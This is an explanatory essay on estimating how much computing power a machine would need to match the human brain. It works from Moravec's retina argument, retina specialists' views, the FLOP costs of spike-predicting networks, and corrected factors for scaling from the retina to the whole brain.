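Jonas and Kording could not discover how a simulated 6502 chip processes information, which shows how serious this problem is. The designers' manuals contained an efficient description of the chip, but someone in Jonas and Kording's position who needed a working copy would have had to simulate the transistors and accept the millionfold overhead.

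This doesn't mean the cortex needs more computing than Moravec estimated, since an efficient program can exist even if nobody knows how to write it. Efficient substitutes exist for neural tissue from the retina, the crab and the locust, but the argument depends on the rest of the brain being like that tissue.

Stephen Larson, who works on simulating the worm *C. elegans*, doubts that assumption and told Carlsmith that the success of simple models may reflect selection. Researchers publish the cases in which a simple model works, and the circuits that remain unexplained may be the ones for which it doesn't. Carlsmith finds another explanation plausible. Researchers can control what enters a sensory system and measure what leaves a motor system, so they would have made more progress on those systems even if neurons deeper in the brain were no harder to model. He also notes that a lack of computing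 power does not seem to be the main obstacle to simulating the worm.

Parts that appear redundant may also have functions that nobody has tested. A very small number of people have no cerebellum, and in some of them intelligence seems only mildly affected, if at all. Others have severe cognitive problems, and many people without a cerebellum have trouble controlling their movements, so a machine might need the cerebellum's share of the computing to do everything a brain does. Carlsmith thinks tasks such as neurosurgery and calligraphy could well depend on the cerebellum.

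Learning may be the most important brain function that the retina fails to represent. The retina adapts to changes in light over seconds or minutes, but Meister reports that researchers have looked for more sophisticated learning there, such as storing images, without finding it. If neurons elsewhere use their internal complexity mainly to learn, a program that replaces the retina leaves out that work. Learning might still add only a modest amount of computing. Chichilnisky expects the retina and the brain to differ in adaptability by degree, and Baccus thinks the standard rules for how synapses change are simple to put into software, but the brain may not use those rules.

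Redundancy that makes the brain robust is different. Where extra neurons exist only to average out noise, a program can omit them.

### What the specialists think

Baccus, Chichilnisky and Meister all think a model can reproduce what the retina does without simulating its biophysics in detail. Meister says that models made of point neurons joined by simple synapses have predicted the retina's output well. He says even these may be more detailed than necessary, because one calculation can often represent a whole population of cells. Chichilnisky expects the best models to be more complicated than the simplest ones in use, but not to include every ion channel.

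Baccus uses the photoreceptor as an example of how complex biology can produce simple behaviour. The cell responds to light through a long chain of chemical reactions, but at any given average light level its response is close to linear, so a program can replace the chain with a weighted sum of recent light. When the average level changes, the cell adjusts the strength and timing of its response, which a program can also do fairly easily. Baccus accepts that some retinal dendrites produce their own spikes. He thinks this might require a network model of the retina to have five layers instead of three, though his laboratory had not found that extra layers helped.

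The evidence is weaker for the cortex, where signals pass back and forth between regions. Baccus says this feedback might make the timing of spikes matter to the millisecond, in which case models based on average firing rates would fail. He expects a program could track the timing without simulating the biophysics.

Some of Carlsmith's other experts are less confident. Erik De Schutter says many common simplifications have no solid scientific basis and persist as "the way we do things". He thinks researchers should study the detailed mechanisms first and work out later what they can leave out. Larson thinks very simple neuron models are unlikely to be enough, and would plan for the worst case while the question is open. Eric Jonas says accounting for active dendrites could conceivably require 10 to 100,000 times as much computing as a model that only adds up a neuron's inputs.

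The consensus at a 2007 workshop on whole brain emulation was that a faithful copy would need a level of detail somewhere between a network of spiking neurons and the cell's chemistry. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that emulating a brain at these two levels would take 10¹⁸ and 10²⁵ FLOP/s, but these figures are for copying a brain rather than doing its tasks.

Experts also disagree about what evolution implies for neuron complexity. Two experts Carlsmith interviewed argued that the first neurons probably did very simple things, and that evolution would have used more of these cells in new arrangements instead of building complex computation into each one. De Schutter replies that evolution works by adding complexity, and that neurons are complex for good reasons.

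The retina specialists' views deserve more weight when they concern the retina than when they concern the cortex, because these specialists have tested their models on a tissue whose output is known. Many of the people Carlsmith interviewed admitted that opinions on this subject, sometimes including their own, can come from gut feeling or the tradition they trained in. Chichilnisky says he knows nobody in the field who thinks detailed biophysical modelling is strictly necessary, but that nobody has proved whether it is.

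He does see one advantage in studying the biophysics. A polynomial can approximate the cosine function over a wide range, but only with many terms, so it is much simpler to use the cosine itself. Similarly, a general-purpose network may need many operations to imitate a neuron that a few well-chosen equations would describe. Baccus also thinks that adding some of the retina's nonlinear mechanisms would probably make his models simpler. The small ELM model of a cortical neuron, whose memory units imitate the slow decay of signals in a real cell, is an existing example of this approach. Knowing more about a neuron's complexity can therefore lower an estimate of the computing needed to replace it.

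## What a machine must do to match the retina

Moravec's estimate of 1,000 MIPS covers only edge and motion detection, but biologists have found that the retina does much more. The computing power a real replacement would need depends on how closely its output must match the retina's.

Moravec requires the machine to detect edges and motion at each point of the image. A much stricter standard is to predict the spikes each ganglion cell would send in response to any scene. Alternatively, the machine might have to give the brain a signal as useful as the retina's, so that a person connected to it would see as well as anyone else.

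A machine that predicted every spike would also give the brain a useful signal, because the brain would receive exactly what it receives now. But a useful signal doesn't have to match every spike. A ganglion cell responds slightly differently each time the same scene appears, and people still see well, so a machine could probably differ from the retina by a similar amount without harming sight. Usefulness is the right standard for estimating what it takes to do the brain's tasks. But nobody has managed to test a full replacement for the retina against it, so estimates of the retina's computing use either detection or spike prediction.

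### What edge and motion detection leaves out

Gollisch and Meister (2010), in *Eye Smarter than Scientists Believed*, propose that each type of ganglion cell in the retina picks out a specific feature of the scene, and they review supporting experiments on several species. Most neuroscientists had long treated the retina as a filter that sharpens the image and adjusts for brightness before passing it to the brain. Gollisch and Meister argue that this job is too simple to explain the retina's anatomy, because the horseshoe crab's eye does both things with only a layer of photoreceptors, while a vertebrate's retina has at least 50 cell types.

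Some ganglion cells fire when a finely textured surface moves, whatever its pattern or direction. Suppose a cell's receptive field has four parts, and a small shift of the texture makes two of them brighter by 1 unit and the other two darker by 1 unit. The changes add up to 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 = 0, so a cell that simply added them would miss the movement. But the bipolar cells in each part pass on only one kind of change, here the increases in brightness, which neuroscientists call rectification. The ganglion cell therefore receives 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 2, and fires.

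A related type of ganglion cell responds to objects that move against their background. Eyes and heads are never still, so the whole image jitters constantly, and an animal has to distinguish this jitter from movement in the scene. Amacrine cells detect motion in the area around the receptive field and inhibit the ganglion cell. When the whole image moves, the inhibition arrives with the excitation and the ganglion cell doesn't fire. It fires when only the object moves, because nothing cancels the excitation.

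Another type fires strongly when a dark object approaches and weakly when it moves sideways. Parts of the image that darken excite the cell, and parts that brighten inhibit it. An approaching dark object darkens the image all around its edge, but one that moves sideways also uncovers bright background behind it, which inhibits the cell.

Several other computations concern timing. When an object moves, the wave of activity it produces among the ganglion cells shifts forward in the direction of motion, which compensates for the photoreceptors' delay in responding to light. If a regularly flashing light skips a flash, some ganglion cells fire when the flash was due. The retina can also suppress vision during saccades, the rapid eye movements that sweep the image across it too fast for the image to be useful.

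In dim light, a rod's response to a single photon is about a thousandth of a volt, which the electrical noise of the surrounding rods could easily swamp. A bipolar cell collects signals from tens of rods, but each signal has to pass a threshold before the cell adds it to the others. The threshold discards half to three quarters of the genuine single-photon signals, but it removes so much noise that the cell still detects dim light better than it would without the threshold. Over a day, the light level varies by a factor of about a billion, while a spiking neuron's output can vary by a factor of only about a hundred, so the retina has to keep adjusting its sensitivity.

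Carlsmith concludes that Moravec's description of the retina is at least incomplete. Moravec's figure need not be far too low, however, because a program can do much of what he left out with little extra arithmetic. Many of the circuits that Gollisch and Meister describe use the same sequence of filtering, applying a threshold and summing. A program that already detects motion in each patch could tell a moving object from jitter by subtracting the average motion of the surrounding patches, which takes a few dozen operations.

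Adapting to light could take much more computing, depending on what the machine has to do. Meister told Open Philanthropy that a model with three changing variables gets light adaptation about 80 per cent right. If updating such a model takes 20 operations, updating it 100 times a second for each of the retina's 100 million photoreceptors takes 2 × 10¹¹ operations per second, 200 times Moravec's figure for the whole retina. Updating it ten times a second for each of a million patches takes only 2 × 10⁸. An edge detector could probably manage with one adjustment per patch, but a program that had to predict spikes in a scene with both bright sun and deep shade might not.

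### Twenty types of output

The number of ganglion cell types gives some idea of how many different jobs the retina does. Chichilnisky told Open Philanthropy in 2020 that the 20 or so types in humans all do very different things, and that mice have perhaps 40.

Counts of ganglion cell types in mice have since risen slightly. *Comprehensive single-cell atlas of the mouse retina* confirms 45 types by comparing gene activity in 77,900 ganglion cells, and splits two of them further. According to *Diversification of multipotential postmitotic mouse retinal ganglion cell precursors into discrete types*, researchers found 47 types when they classified cells by structure under the electron microscope, and 42 in one of two studies that used responses to light.

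The count of ganglion cell types in humans has barely changed. The review *Human pluripotent stem cell-derived retinal ganglion cells* gives about 18 types for primates, including humans. *Evolution of neuronal cell classes and types in the vertebrate retina* sorts the ganglion cells of many mammals into 21 groups that match across species. But the circuits that feed the ganglion cells look more varied than they used to. *Integrated multi-omics single cell atlas of the human retina* distinguishes 73 types of amacrine cell, nearly twice as many as an earlier study.

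Each type of ganglion cell covers the whole visual field, so the optic nerve carries about 20 different versions of the image. If all types were equally common, each version would use 50,000 of the million fibres. Moravec counted one detection per fibre, so his number of outputs is still right, but the program has to do about 20 kinds of calculation instead of two. That makes the program harder to write, but it takes more computing only if the additional calculations are longer than the 100 instructions he allowed.

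### Networks that predict spikes

Researchers can now use models that reproduce the behavior of ganglion cells to estimate how much computing power a machine needs to match the retina. They show a film to a piece of living retina in a dish, record the ganglion cells' spikes, and train a network to predict those spikes from the film. They then test the network on new film.

The simplest models take a weighted sum of the recent light across a cell's receptive field and convert it into a firing rate. They work fairly well for flickering patterns but worse for natural scenes. *Retinal processing of natural scenes* (2025), a review, explains that models for still images commonly use two rounds of summing and rectifying, but that even two may not be enough for moving scenes. Deep networks currently predict responses best, but they are hard to interpret.

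Maheswaranathan, McIntosh and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting the retinal neural code for natural scenes*, used a three-layer network because signals are strongly rectified at three points between the photoreceptors and the optic nerve. They trained it on the responses of salamander ganglion cells to 50 minutes of natural images, which changed every second and jittered as they would with small eye movements. The network's predictions correlated with the recorded responses at more than 0.7, while the retina's responses to repeated showings of the same images correlated with each other at 0.8. Carlsmith based his estimate on a version of the network that the researchers had released in 2019.

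A perfect model could score higher than the retina's figure of 0.8, though. That figure is the correlation between two averages of recorded responses, both of which contain noise, whereas a perfect model's prediction would contain none. If two equally noisy averages correlate at 0.8, a perfect model would correlate with either of them at √0.8, or about 0.89. A model that scores 0.7 against such an average explains 0.7² ÷ 0.8 = 61 per cent of the variation that isn't noise, so it has more room to improve than comparing 0.7 with 0.8 suggests.

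The network also reproduced many effects that biologists had discovered using artificial stimuli such as flashing spots and moving bars. Its output shifted forward to compensate for motion and rose when a regular flash failed to appear. It responded sooner to stronger flashes, as real ganglion cells do. The researchers hadn't trained it on any of these stimuli. A single network can therefore do much of what Moravec's description leaves out, without a separate program for each effect. Its input covers only the previous 400 milliseconds, so it can't reproduce anything that depends on earlier light, such as the slower kinds of adaptation.

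Carlsmith's other example is a network that Batty and colleagues published in 2017. They trained it on primate cells, which are a better guide to the human retina than a salamander's. It has two recurrent layers, meaning that each receives its own previous output as well as new input. It captured about 80 per cent of the explainable variance, the part of the variation in a cell's response that isn't noise.

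These results call for caution. *Modeling Retinal Ganglion Cells with Neural Differential Equations* (2025) describes a rebuilt version of the salamander network that didn't reach the published accuracy. The researchers had to guess some details that the original paper left out, which may explain the difference. The networks' inputs were also small and in black and white. Baccus, who led the salamander work, told Open Philanthropy in 2020 that his laboratory hadn't really tested dim light or rapid changes between bright and dim. It also hadn't checked whether the model reproduced correlations between cells, which most of his colleagues think the brain uses.

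Researchers have since addressed some of these gaps. *Adaptation of retinal discriminability to natural scenes* presents a network that captures both how ganglion cells respond to natural scenes and how the random variations in their responses are correlated. In *Biophysical neural adaptation mechanisms enable artificial neural networks*, Idrees, Manookin and colleagues (2024) improved networks' predictions under changing conditions by including the way real cells adapt.

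Baccus thought full models of the retina's responses to natural scenes were close, and that scaled-up versions of his fairly small networks would probably be adequate. Chichilnisky, who also spoke to Open Philanthropy, said the field was "not that close" to reproducing the retina's code. His laboratory had recorded about 50 billion spikes from some 500,000 ganglion cells, but he thought even this might not be enough, since nobody can test every possible scene. Different people's retinas may also use somewhat different codes. He still believed an adequate model was possible.

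### How much computing the networks use

Baccus and his colleagues worked out how many operations the salamander network needs. The network takes in a film of 50 by 50 pixels, in 10-millisecond frames, and processes the last 40 frames at a time. Each unit in the first layer covers a square of 15 by 15 pixels in all 40 frames. It multiplies each of these 9,000 values by a weight, adds up the results and applies a threshold. The first two layers each have eight kinds of unit, repeated across the image.

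| Layer | Operations per unit | Units | Operations per 10 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 15 × 15 × 40 × 2 + 1 = 18,001 | 36 × 36 × 8 = 10,368 | 187 million |
| Second | 11 × 11 × 8 × 2 + 1 = 1,937 | 26 × 26 × 8 = 5,408 | 10.5 million |
| Output for one ganglion cell | 26 × 26 × 8 × 2 = 10,816 | 1 | 0.01 million |
| **Total** | | | **197 million** |

The network does this 100 times per second, which makes about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s.

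The network's first two layers are the same whichever ganglion cell it is predicting, so predicting another cell only adds an output, at about 11,000 operations per step. Baccus could easily imagine using one network for 2,500 cells, one for each pixel of the input. That network would need 2.24 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, or about 9 million per cell. Carlsmith rounds this to 10⁷, which gives 10¹³ FLOP/s for the retina's million ganglion cells. If each cell needed its own copy of the network, the retina would need 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.

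Carlsmith wasn't confident that 2,500 was the right number of cells, and the choice greatly affects the estimate. A typical experiment records from 5 to 15 cells. Dividing the network's computation among only ten cells would give 2 × 10⁹ FLOP/s per cell and 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the retina.

One way to check his choice is to imagine a single network covering the whole retina, with a million pixels and one ganglion cell for each pixel. Every pixel would need eight units in the first layer, eight in the second and one output:

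8 × 18,001 + 8 × 1,937 + 10,816 ≈ 170,000 operations per 10 ms

This comes to 1.7 × 10¹³ FLOP/s for the retina, less than twice Carlsmith's figure. The total would rise to about 8 × 10¹³ FLOP/s if the input had one pixel for each of the retina's five million cones and each filter still covered the same number of pixels.

The primate network uses much smaller layers but runs more often. It processes a patch of 31 by 31 pixels with 50 units in each layer, and each layer also takes in its own 50 previous outputs. One step therefore takes (961 + 50) × 50 + (50 + 50) × 50 ≈ 56,000 multiply-adds, or about 110,000 operations. With a step every 0.83 milliseconds, that makes about 10⁸ FLOP/s. Carlsmith didn't know how many ganglion cells could share a network, so he allowed one per cell, which gives 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for the retina. Sharing networks between neighbouring cells would lower the figure.

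These estimates for the retina are 10,000 and 100,000 times as high as Moravec's.

| Program | Operations per step for each ganglion cell | Steps per second | FLOP/s per cell | FLOP/s for the retina |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec's edge and motion detection | 100 | 10 | 10³ | 10⁹ |
| Salamander network, 2,500 cells | 90,000 | 100 | about 10⁷ | 10¹³ |
| Primate network, one cell | 110,000 | 1,200 | about 10⁸ | 10¹⁴ |

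The two networks use similar amounts of computing per step, so the tenfold difference between them comes almost entirely from how often they run. The salamander network runs ten times as often as Moravec's program and uses 900 times as much computing per step.

Part of that additional work is needed because the networks' task is harder. A detector that compares a patch with its surroundings needs a few dozen pixels from one or two frames, while the networks have to predict how strongly a cell will fire from everything that might have affected it over the last few hundred milliseconds. But the networks' designers wanted accurate predictions and a model they could study. Unlike Moravec, who wrote programs for slow computers, they had no particular reason to minimise the number of operations.

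### How much of the computing is unnecessary

The first layer of the salamander network does most of the computation, much of it inefficiently. Each filter has a separate weight for every pixel in every frame, 9,000 in all. A designer could instead give each filter one set of weights for the 225 pixels and another for the 40 frames. The program would compute a weighted sum of the pixels in each new frame, store it, and then take a weighted sum of the last 40 results. This takes 225 + 40 = 265 multiply-adds instead of 9,000, about 34 times fewer.

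The saving for the whole network is much smaller. With 2,500 ganglion cells, the first layer needs 5.5 million operations per step instead of 187 million, but the second layer still needs 10.5 million and the outputs need 27 million. The total falls by about four-fifths, from 224 million to 43 million, and the estimate for the retina falls to 1.7 × 10¹².

The outputs now take the most computing, because each one takes input from the whole of the second layer, an area 1.3 millimetres across. Limiting each ganglion cell to an area of 11 by 11 units, or about half a millimetre across, would reduce the total to 21 million operations. The retina would then need about 8 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s.

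Nobody seems to have tested whether the salamander network would stay as accurate after both changes. A single filter that treats space and time separately can't prefer one direction of motion, although later layers can produce that preference by combining several filters. Such filters are still common. *The openretina Project* (D'Agostino, Zenkel and colleagues, 2026) uses them in an open software package for building and comparing models of the retina.

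The package includes recordings from mice, salamanders and marmoset monkeys. Its standard networks explained between 45 and 71 per cent of the explainable variance in responses to natural films, depending on the dataset. D'Agostino and colleagues warn against reading much into the differences, because the recordings differ in species, method and number of repetitions. But they conclude that even the best current models leave a substantial part of the retina's response unexplained.

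Closing this gap might take more computing. On one set of mouse recordings, the networks did better when the researchers increased the number of input pixels 16-fold, from 18 by 16 to 72 by 64. Networks also did better than the simple models that use one weighted sum.

But some very simple models do surprisingly well. Sridhar, Vystrčilová and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling spatial contrast sensitivity in responses of primate retinal ganglion cells*, recorded from marmoset retinas and added just one quantity to the usual weighted sum. Their model uses both the average light in a cell's receptive field and how much the light varies from point to point within it. Fine light and dark stripes can have the same average as a plain grey area but vary far more. After measuring each cell's receptive field and its response over time, the researchers had to fit only four more numbers.

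For natural films, the additional quantity improved the model's correlation with the recorded responses by about 5 per cent for two common types of cell and by 32 per cent for a group of cells with large receptive fields. It made no difference for OFF midget cells, which have small receptive fields within which a natural scene usually varies little. Most of a primate's ganglion cells are midget cells, so a plain weighted sum may do nearly as well as this model for a large share of the optic nerve.

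Sridhar and colleagues also compared their model with one that divides the receptive field into smaller parts and rectifies each part separately, as the retina does. Their simpler model predicted responses to flickering checkerboards better, probably because the other had too many parameters to estimate accurately from the recordings. So a more realistic structure doesn't necessarily improve a model's predictions, at least when data are limited.

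To estimate roughly how much computing their model needs, suppose a receptive field covers 100 pixels and the cell's response depends on 40 frames. Filtering the pixels over time takes 100 × 40 × 2 = 8,000 operations, the weighted average takes 200 and the measure of variation about 400. The total is less than 9,000 operations per step, a tenth of what the salamander network uses for each cell. At 100 steps per second, modelling the whole retina would take a little under 10¹² FLOP/s, and less if neighbouring cells shared some of the filtering.

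Baccus suggested another approach, with about one model unit per retinal cell, each computing a weighted sum and applying a threshold. Engineers could perhaps use even fewer units. Using Sarpeshkar's figure of a billion synapses, one multiplication and one addition per synapse every 10 milliseconds comes to 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s. Doubling this to account for light adaptation in the photoreceptors gives 4 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s.

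These calculations suggest that about 10¹² FLOP/s could be enough to predict the retina's output about as well as current networks do, though nobody has built such a program and tested it on a whole retina. If so, inefficient design accounts for one or two of the four to five orders of magnitude between the networks and Moravec's estimate. A better design likewise allowed a model of the same cortical cell to run with thousands of times less computation. Most of the remaining gap comes from processing the image more often and using more of its recent history, and it is unclear how much of this the brain needs.

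### A signal the brain can use

Baccus expects researchers to agree that a model captures everything the retina sends to the brain if it meets two conditions. It must match each cell's response as closely as the cell's own responses to repeated showings of the same stimulus match each other, and it must reproduce all the correlations between cells. But he points out that such scores don't account for what a signal means, so a model that misses a tiger hiding in the bushes might lose very little accuracy. If a cell's response to the tiger takes up one typical second of a 1,000-second film, missing it entirely lowers the share of variance explained by about a tenth of a percentage point.

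Small errors may also be harmless. Chichilnisky says that researchers who find an inaccuracy in a model generally don't know whether it matters or whether a person would notice it.

Reconstructing images from the spikes is one way to find out what they convey. Wu, Brackbill and colleagues (2024) did this with spikes from primate ganglion cells in *Fixational eye movements enhance the precision of visual information*, and found that the small movements the eyes make while looking at one spot help the retina transmit finer information. Researchers could also reconstruct images from a model's spikes and check whether they lose anything important compared with images from a real retina's spikes. This would measure only the information that reaches the brain, not how much of it the brain uses.

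If researchers knew what the retina's signals were for, engineers could design for that purpose instead of copying individual cells. Zenke Lab's *Paper* summarizes research on a network of spiking model neurons. The researchers trained the network on natural films and limited the resources it could use, roughly as a limited energy supply would. When trained to predict what would happen about 100 milliseconds later, the network developed receptive fields like the retina's and reproduced several well-known effects. This suggests that much of what Gollisch and Meister describe may follow from one general purpose, but it doesn't show how much computing a program with that purpose would need.

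The most direct test would be to connect an artificial retina to a person's optic nerve and measure how well they could see. Meister told Open Philanthropy in 2019 that 30 years of work on implants had achieved very little. People with implants were still functionally blind and could tell letters apart only if a single letter filled their whole field of view.

Meister thinks the main obstacle is delivering signals to the optic nerve rather than computing them. He says people in the field generally agree that they could compute spikes that would let the brain see if they could connect a device to each fibre of the optic nerve separately. An electrode on the retina stimulates many fibres at once, and engineers don't know beforehand which ones or what types of cell they belong to. If it stimulates ON and OFF cells together, for example, it signals that the same place is getting both brighter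 and darker. Engineers also can't get data into the eye fast enough.

Researchers are still trying to predict which currents will make a given cell fire. *Learning Biophysical Models of Large-Scale Multineuronal Data to Enable Precise Neurostimulation* (2026) reports Hodgkin-Huxley models fitted to recordings from 198 macaque ganglion cells. For 37 of them, the researchers also tested whether the models could predict the effect of passing current through three electrodes at once. Detailed biophysics is useful here because the stimulating device has to control living cells. A program that replaced those cells wouldn't need to model how they react to an electrode.

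Computing does cause difficulties, because large networks need hardware that uses a lot of power, which Chichilnisky notes is a problem for a device worn on the head or implanted in the eye. But if Meister is right about the main obstacle, the poor results of implants are not evidence that the retina does more computing than Moravec thought. They don't support his estimate either, because there is no working replacement to show how little computing is enough.

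The PRIMA implant, whose trial results appeared in 2025, replaces dead photoreceptors and stimulates the surviving retinal cells that would have received their signals. Those cells still process the image before it reaches the optic nerve, so even an excellent result would reveal little about how much computing it takes to replace them.

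## From the retina to the whole brain

Moravec's program for the retina's job needs 10⁹ operations per second, and the networks that predict the retina's spikes need 10¹³ or 10¹⁴. Estimating the whole brain's computing power from these figures means multiplying by the scaling factor, *s*, for the brain's larger size, and by the density ratio, *k*, for any difference in computing per unit of tissue. Nobody has measured *k*, and the published figures for *s* are surprisingly poor, although anatomists can measure it.

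### How many retinas make a brain

"Larger" can refer to weight, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. Carlsmith worked out a factor for each and applied it to the three figures for the retina. These are the resulting totals for the brain, in operations per second, with *k* set to 1:

| Basis for *s* | *s* | Edge and motion detection (10⁹) | Salamander network (10¹³) | Primate network (10¹⁴) |
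|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass or volume | 4,000 to 100,000 | 4 × 10¹² to 10¹⁴ | 4 × 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ | 4 × 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ |
| Neurons | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10¹² to 10¹³ | 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ | 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ |
| Synapses | 100,000 to 1,000,000 | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ | 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰ |
| Energy use | 4,000 | 4 × 10¹² | 4 × 10¹⁶ | 4 × 10¹⁷ |

The factor for neurons is about 1,000 if we count all 100 million photoreceptors. In bright light, vision depends on the five million cones, and Baccus told Open Philanthropy that the retina has about ten million cells besides its photoreceptors. That leaves about 15 million cells at work, which raises the factor to nearly 6,000. The factor for synapses depends on Sarpeshkar's figure of a billion synapses in the retina, and Carlsmith didn't know where Sarpeshkar got that figure.

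The totals run from 10¹² to 10²⁰. The choice of program for the retina accounts for a factor of 100,000, and the choice of basis for scaling up accounts for a factor of 1,000. Carlsmith treats the totals from the two networks as only weak evidence that the brain needs more than his mechanistic range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, partly because the networks may be inefficient. A more efficient program that predicted spikes with 10¹² FLOP/s would give 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for the brain.

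### Measuring the retina

Moravec's factor of 100,000 doesn't fit his own measurements. He describes a retina less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, so its volume is at most 0.05 cubic centimetres. His brain volume of 1,500 cubic centimetres is therefore at least 30,000 times as large. A factor of 100,000 would require a retina of that thickness to have an area of only 0.3 square centimetres. His later figure of 0.02 grams for the retina gives a factor of 75,000. Sarpeshkar's figures for the retina, an area of 25 square centimetres and a thickness of 0.16 millimetres, give a factor of less than 4,000.

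Neither area can be right. An adult eye is about 24 millimetres across, so the surface of the entire eyeball is only about 18 square centimetres. Sarpeshkar's retina wouldn't fit inside it, and Moravec's would cover about 5 per cent of it. The retina actually lines roughly 70 per cent of the inside of the eye, which is about 22 millimetres across:

area ≈ 0.7 × π × (2.2 cm)² ≈ 11 cm²

The average thickness is harder to calculate from geometry, so the last two rows of this table combine the corrected area with each published thickness.

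| Source of the area | Area (cm²) | Thickness (mm) | Volume (cm³) | *s* by volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | under 1 | 0.5 | under 0.05 | over 30,000 |
| Sarpeshkar | 25 | 0.16 | 0.4 | 3,750 |
| Geometry of the eye | 11 | 0.16 | 0.18 | about 8,500 |
| Geometry of the eye | 11 | 0.5 | 0.55 | about 2,700 |

If the whole retina counts, Moravec's factor is 12 to 37 times too high. The corrected factor scales his estimate of 10⁹ operations per second for the retina to between 3 × 10¹² and 9 × 10¹² for the brain. That is close to the 10¹³ he published in 1988 and later replaced.

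Moravec could object to counting the whole retina, since his figure of 0.02 grams leaves out the photoreceptors. Sarpeshkar assigned the rods half of the retina's weight, and leaving out that half only doubles the factor, to between 5,500 and 17,000. An estimator who excludes tissue that does little computing from the retina should also exclude it from the brain. Much of the brain is white matter, mainly long axons that connect distant regions, and subtracting it would lower the factor again.

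The factor for energy use depends on the retina's weight, so it isn't an independent check. Sarpeshkar multiplied the rods' weight by an amount of energy per gram to estimate that they use 2.1 milliwatts in the dark. If the retina weighs 0.18 grams instead of 0.4, its energy use falls in proportion, and the factor rises from 4,000 to about 9,000.

### Neurons or volume

In the 1998 commentary on Moravec's article, Anders Sandberg objected to scaling by volume. He argued that the retina and the rest of the brain differ too much in their structure and constraints for their volumes to be comparable. He preferred to scale by the number of neurons, using 10¹¹ to 10¹² for the brain and 10⁸ for the retina. This gave a scaling factor of 1,000 to 10,000, and he concluded that Moravec's 100 million MIPS might be one or two orders of magnitude too small.

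Sandberg had the direction wrong, because a retina of 1,000 MIPS multiplied by 1,000 to 10,000 gives 1 million to 10 million MIPS. On his figures, Moravec's estimate was 10 to 100 times too large. Sandberg also made a separate estimate that was higher than Moravec's. He grouped the neurons of the cortex into about 10⁸ columns, small clusters that he assumed act as units, with 10¹⁴ links between them. At 100 spikes per second on each link and one instruction per spike, the cortex would need 10¹⁰ MIPS. But this estimate is mechanistic and doesn't use the retina.

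Moravec defended the use of volume by arguing that evolution can make two small neurons as easily as one neuron twice as large, because both options take the same materials and energy. He therefore expected evolution to get as much useful computation as possible out of each unit of volume, however many neurons that took. He suggested that one neuron with 10,000 synapses might do the work of 50 neurons with 50 synapses each. In that example, counting neurons would underrate the large cell by a factor of 50, while counting synapses would overrate it by a factor of four, since the 50 small cells have only 2,500 synapses in total.

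He was not persuaded by Sandberg's count of spikes along links. In his view, it is "the final computation that matters, not the fuss in doing it".

The premise about energy use has some support. If the brain uses 20 watts, a factor of 4,000 implies that the retina uses 5 milliwatts. With Sarpeshkar's figure of 0.4 grams for the retina's weight, both tissues then use about 13 milliwatts per gram. The conclusion is less certain, because evolution favours tissue that helps an animal survive and reproduce relative to the resources it uses, and that need not be the tissue that does the most computing. A cubic centimetre of brain that mostly stores memories could be well worth its energy while doing little computing.

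With a more accurate measurement of the retina's area, it matters much less whether we scale up to the whole brain by volume or by neuron count. With Moravec's figures, that choice changed the estimate of the brain's computing power by a factor of 100. With the corrected area, the brain has 2,700 to 8,500 times the retina's volume and about 860 times its neurons, so the two methods differ by a factor of three to ten. Moravec was right that the retina's neurons are unusually small and tightly packed, but he greatly overestimated by how much.

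### Density per what?

The value of *k* for the same brain depends on the basis for *s*. Suppose, with invented figures, that replacing the retina takes 10¹¹ FLOP/s and replacing the brain takes 10¹⁵, which is 10,000 times as much. Suppose also that the brain has 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times as many synapses. If *s* is based on neurons, *k* is 10, because each neuron in the brain needs ten times as much computing as one in the retina. If *s* is based on synapses, *k* is 0.1, because each synapse needs a tenth as much.

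An argument that *k* is above or below 1 therefore has to specify a unit, because otherwise it is easy to count the same thing twice. Cortical neurons have many more inputs than retinal ones, which is a good reason to expect *k* to be above 1 per neuron. But scaling by synapses already accounts for those inputs. From here on, *k* is the ratio per cubic centimetre, as Moravec used it.

### Why the rest of the brain might need more

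The most obvious difference is the number of connections. Baccus told Open Philanthropy that a neuron in the cortex can have tens of thousands of inputs, while Sarpeshkar's figure implies about ten synapses per neuron in the retina. The corrected volumes imply that a cubic centimetre of brain contains 12 to 370 times as many synapses as a cubic centimetre of retina. If every synapse took the same amount of computing, *k* would be between 12 and 370.

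However, the brain's synapses are probably much less active than the retina's. Carlsmith uses a range of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second for each synapse in the brain, while Sarpeshkar assumed that each synapse in the retina performs 12 calculations per second. If each spike or calculation counts as one operation, a synapse in the brain needs between 1/120 and 1/12 as much computing as one in the retina. Combining the two ranges puts *k* between about 0.1 and 30.

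That calculation is crude because it relies on a synapse count of unknown origin and estimates the computation of individual parts, which the functional method was supposed to avoid. Still, it shows that dense connections don't by themselves make *k* much larger than 1. Eric Drexler went further in a 2019 report that Carlsmith cites, assuming that typical brain tissue has less immediate neural activity per unit of volume than a retina in use.

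Baccus thought feedback might be the trickiest difference between the retina and the cortex, since models without it predict the retina's output fairly well but the cortex has a lot of it. Feedback alone doesn't increase the number of operations per second, because a program has to update a connection equally often whichever way the signal travels. It would matter if it made the exact timing of spikes important, which Baccus thought possible, because a simulation might then need shorter time steps. Running the salamander network in steps of 1 millisecond instead of 10 would take up to ten times as much computing. The primate network already uses steps that short, so an estimate that starts from its 10¹⁴ FLOP/s already includes the extra computing.

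The computing needed for learning is harder to bound. Figures based on networks that imitate the retina leave it out, because those networks stop changing once researchers have trained them. Carlsmith considers the retina's limited ability to learn an especially important difference from the rest of the brain. On his mechanistic figures, learning doubles the total if it takes as much computing per spike as transmission does, and multiplies it by about a hundred if transmission takes 1 FLOP per spike and learning takes 100.

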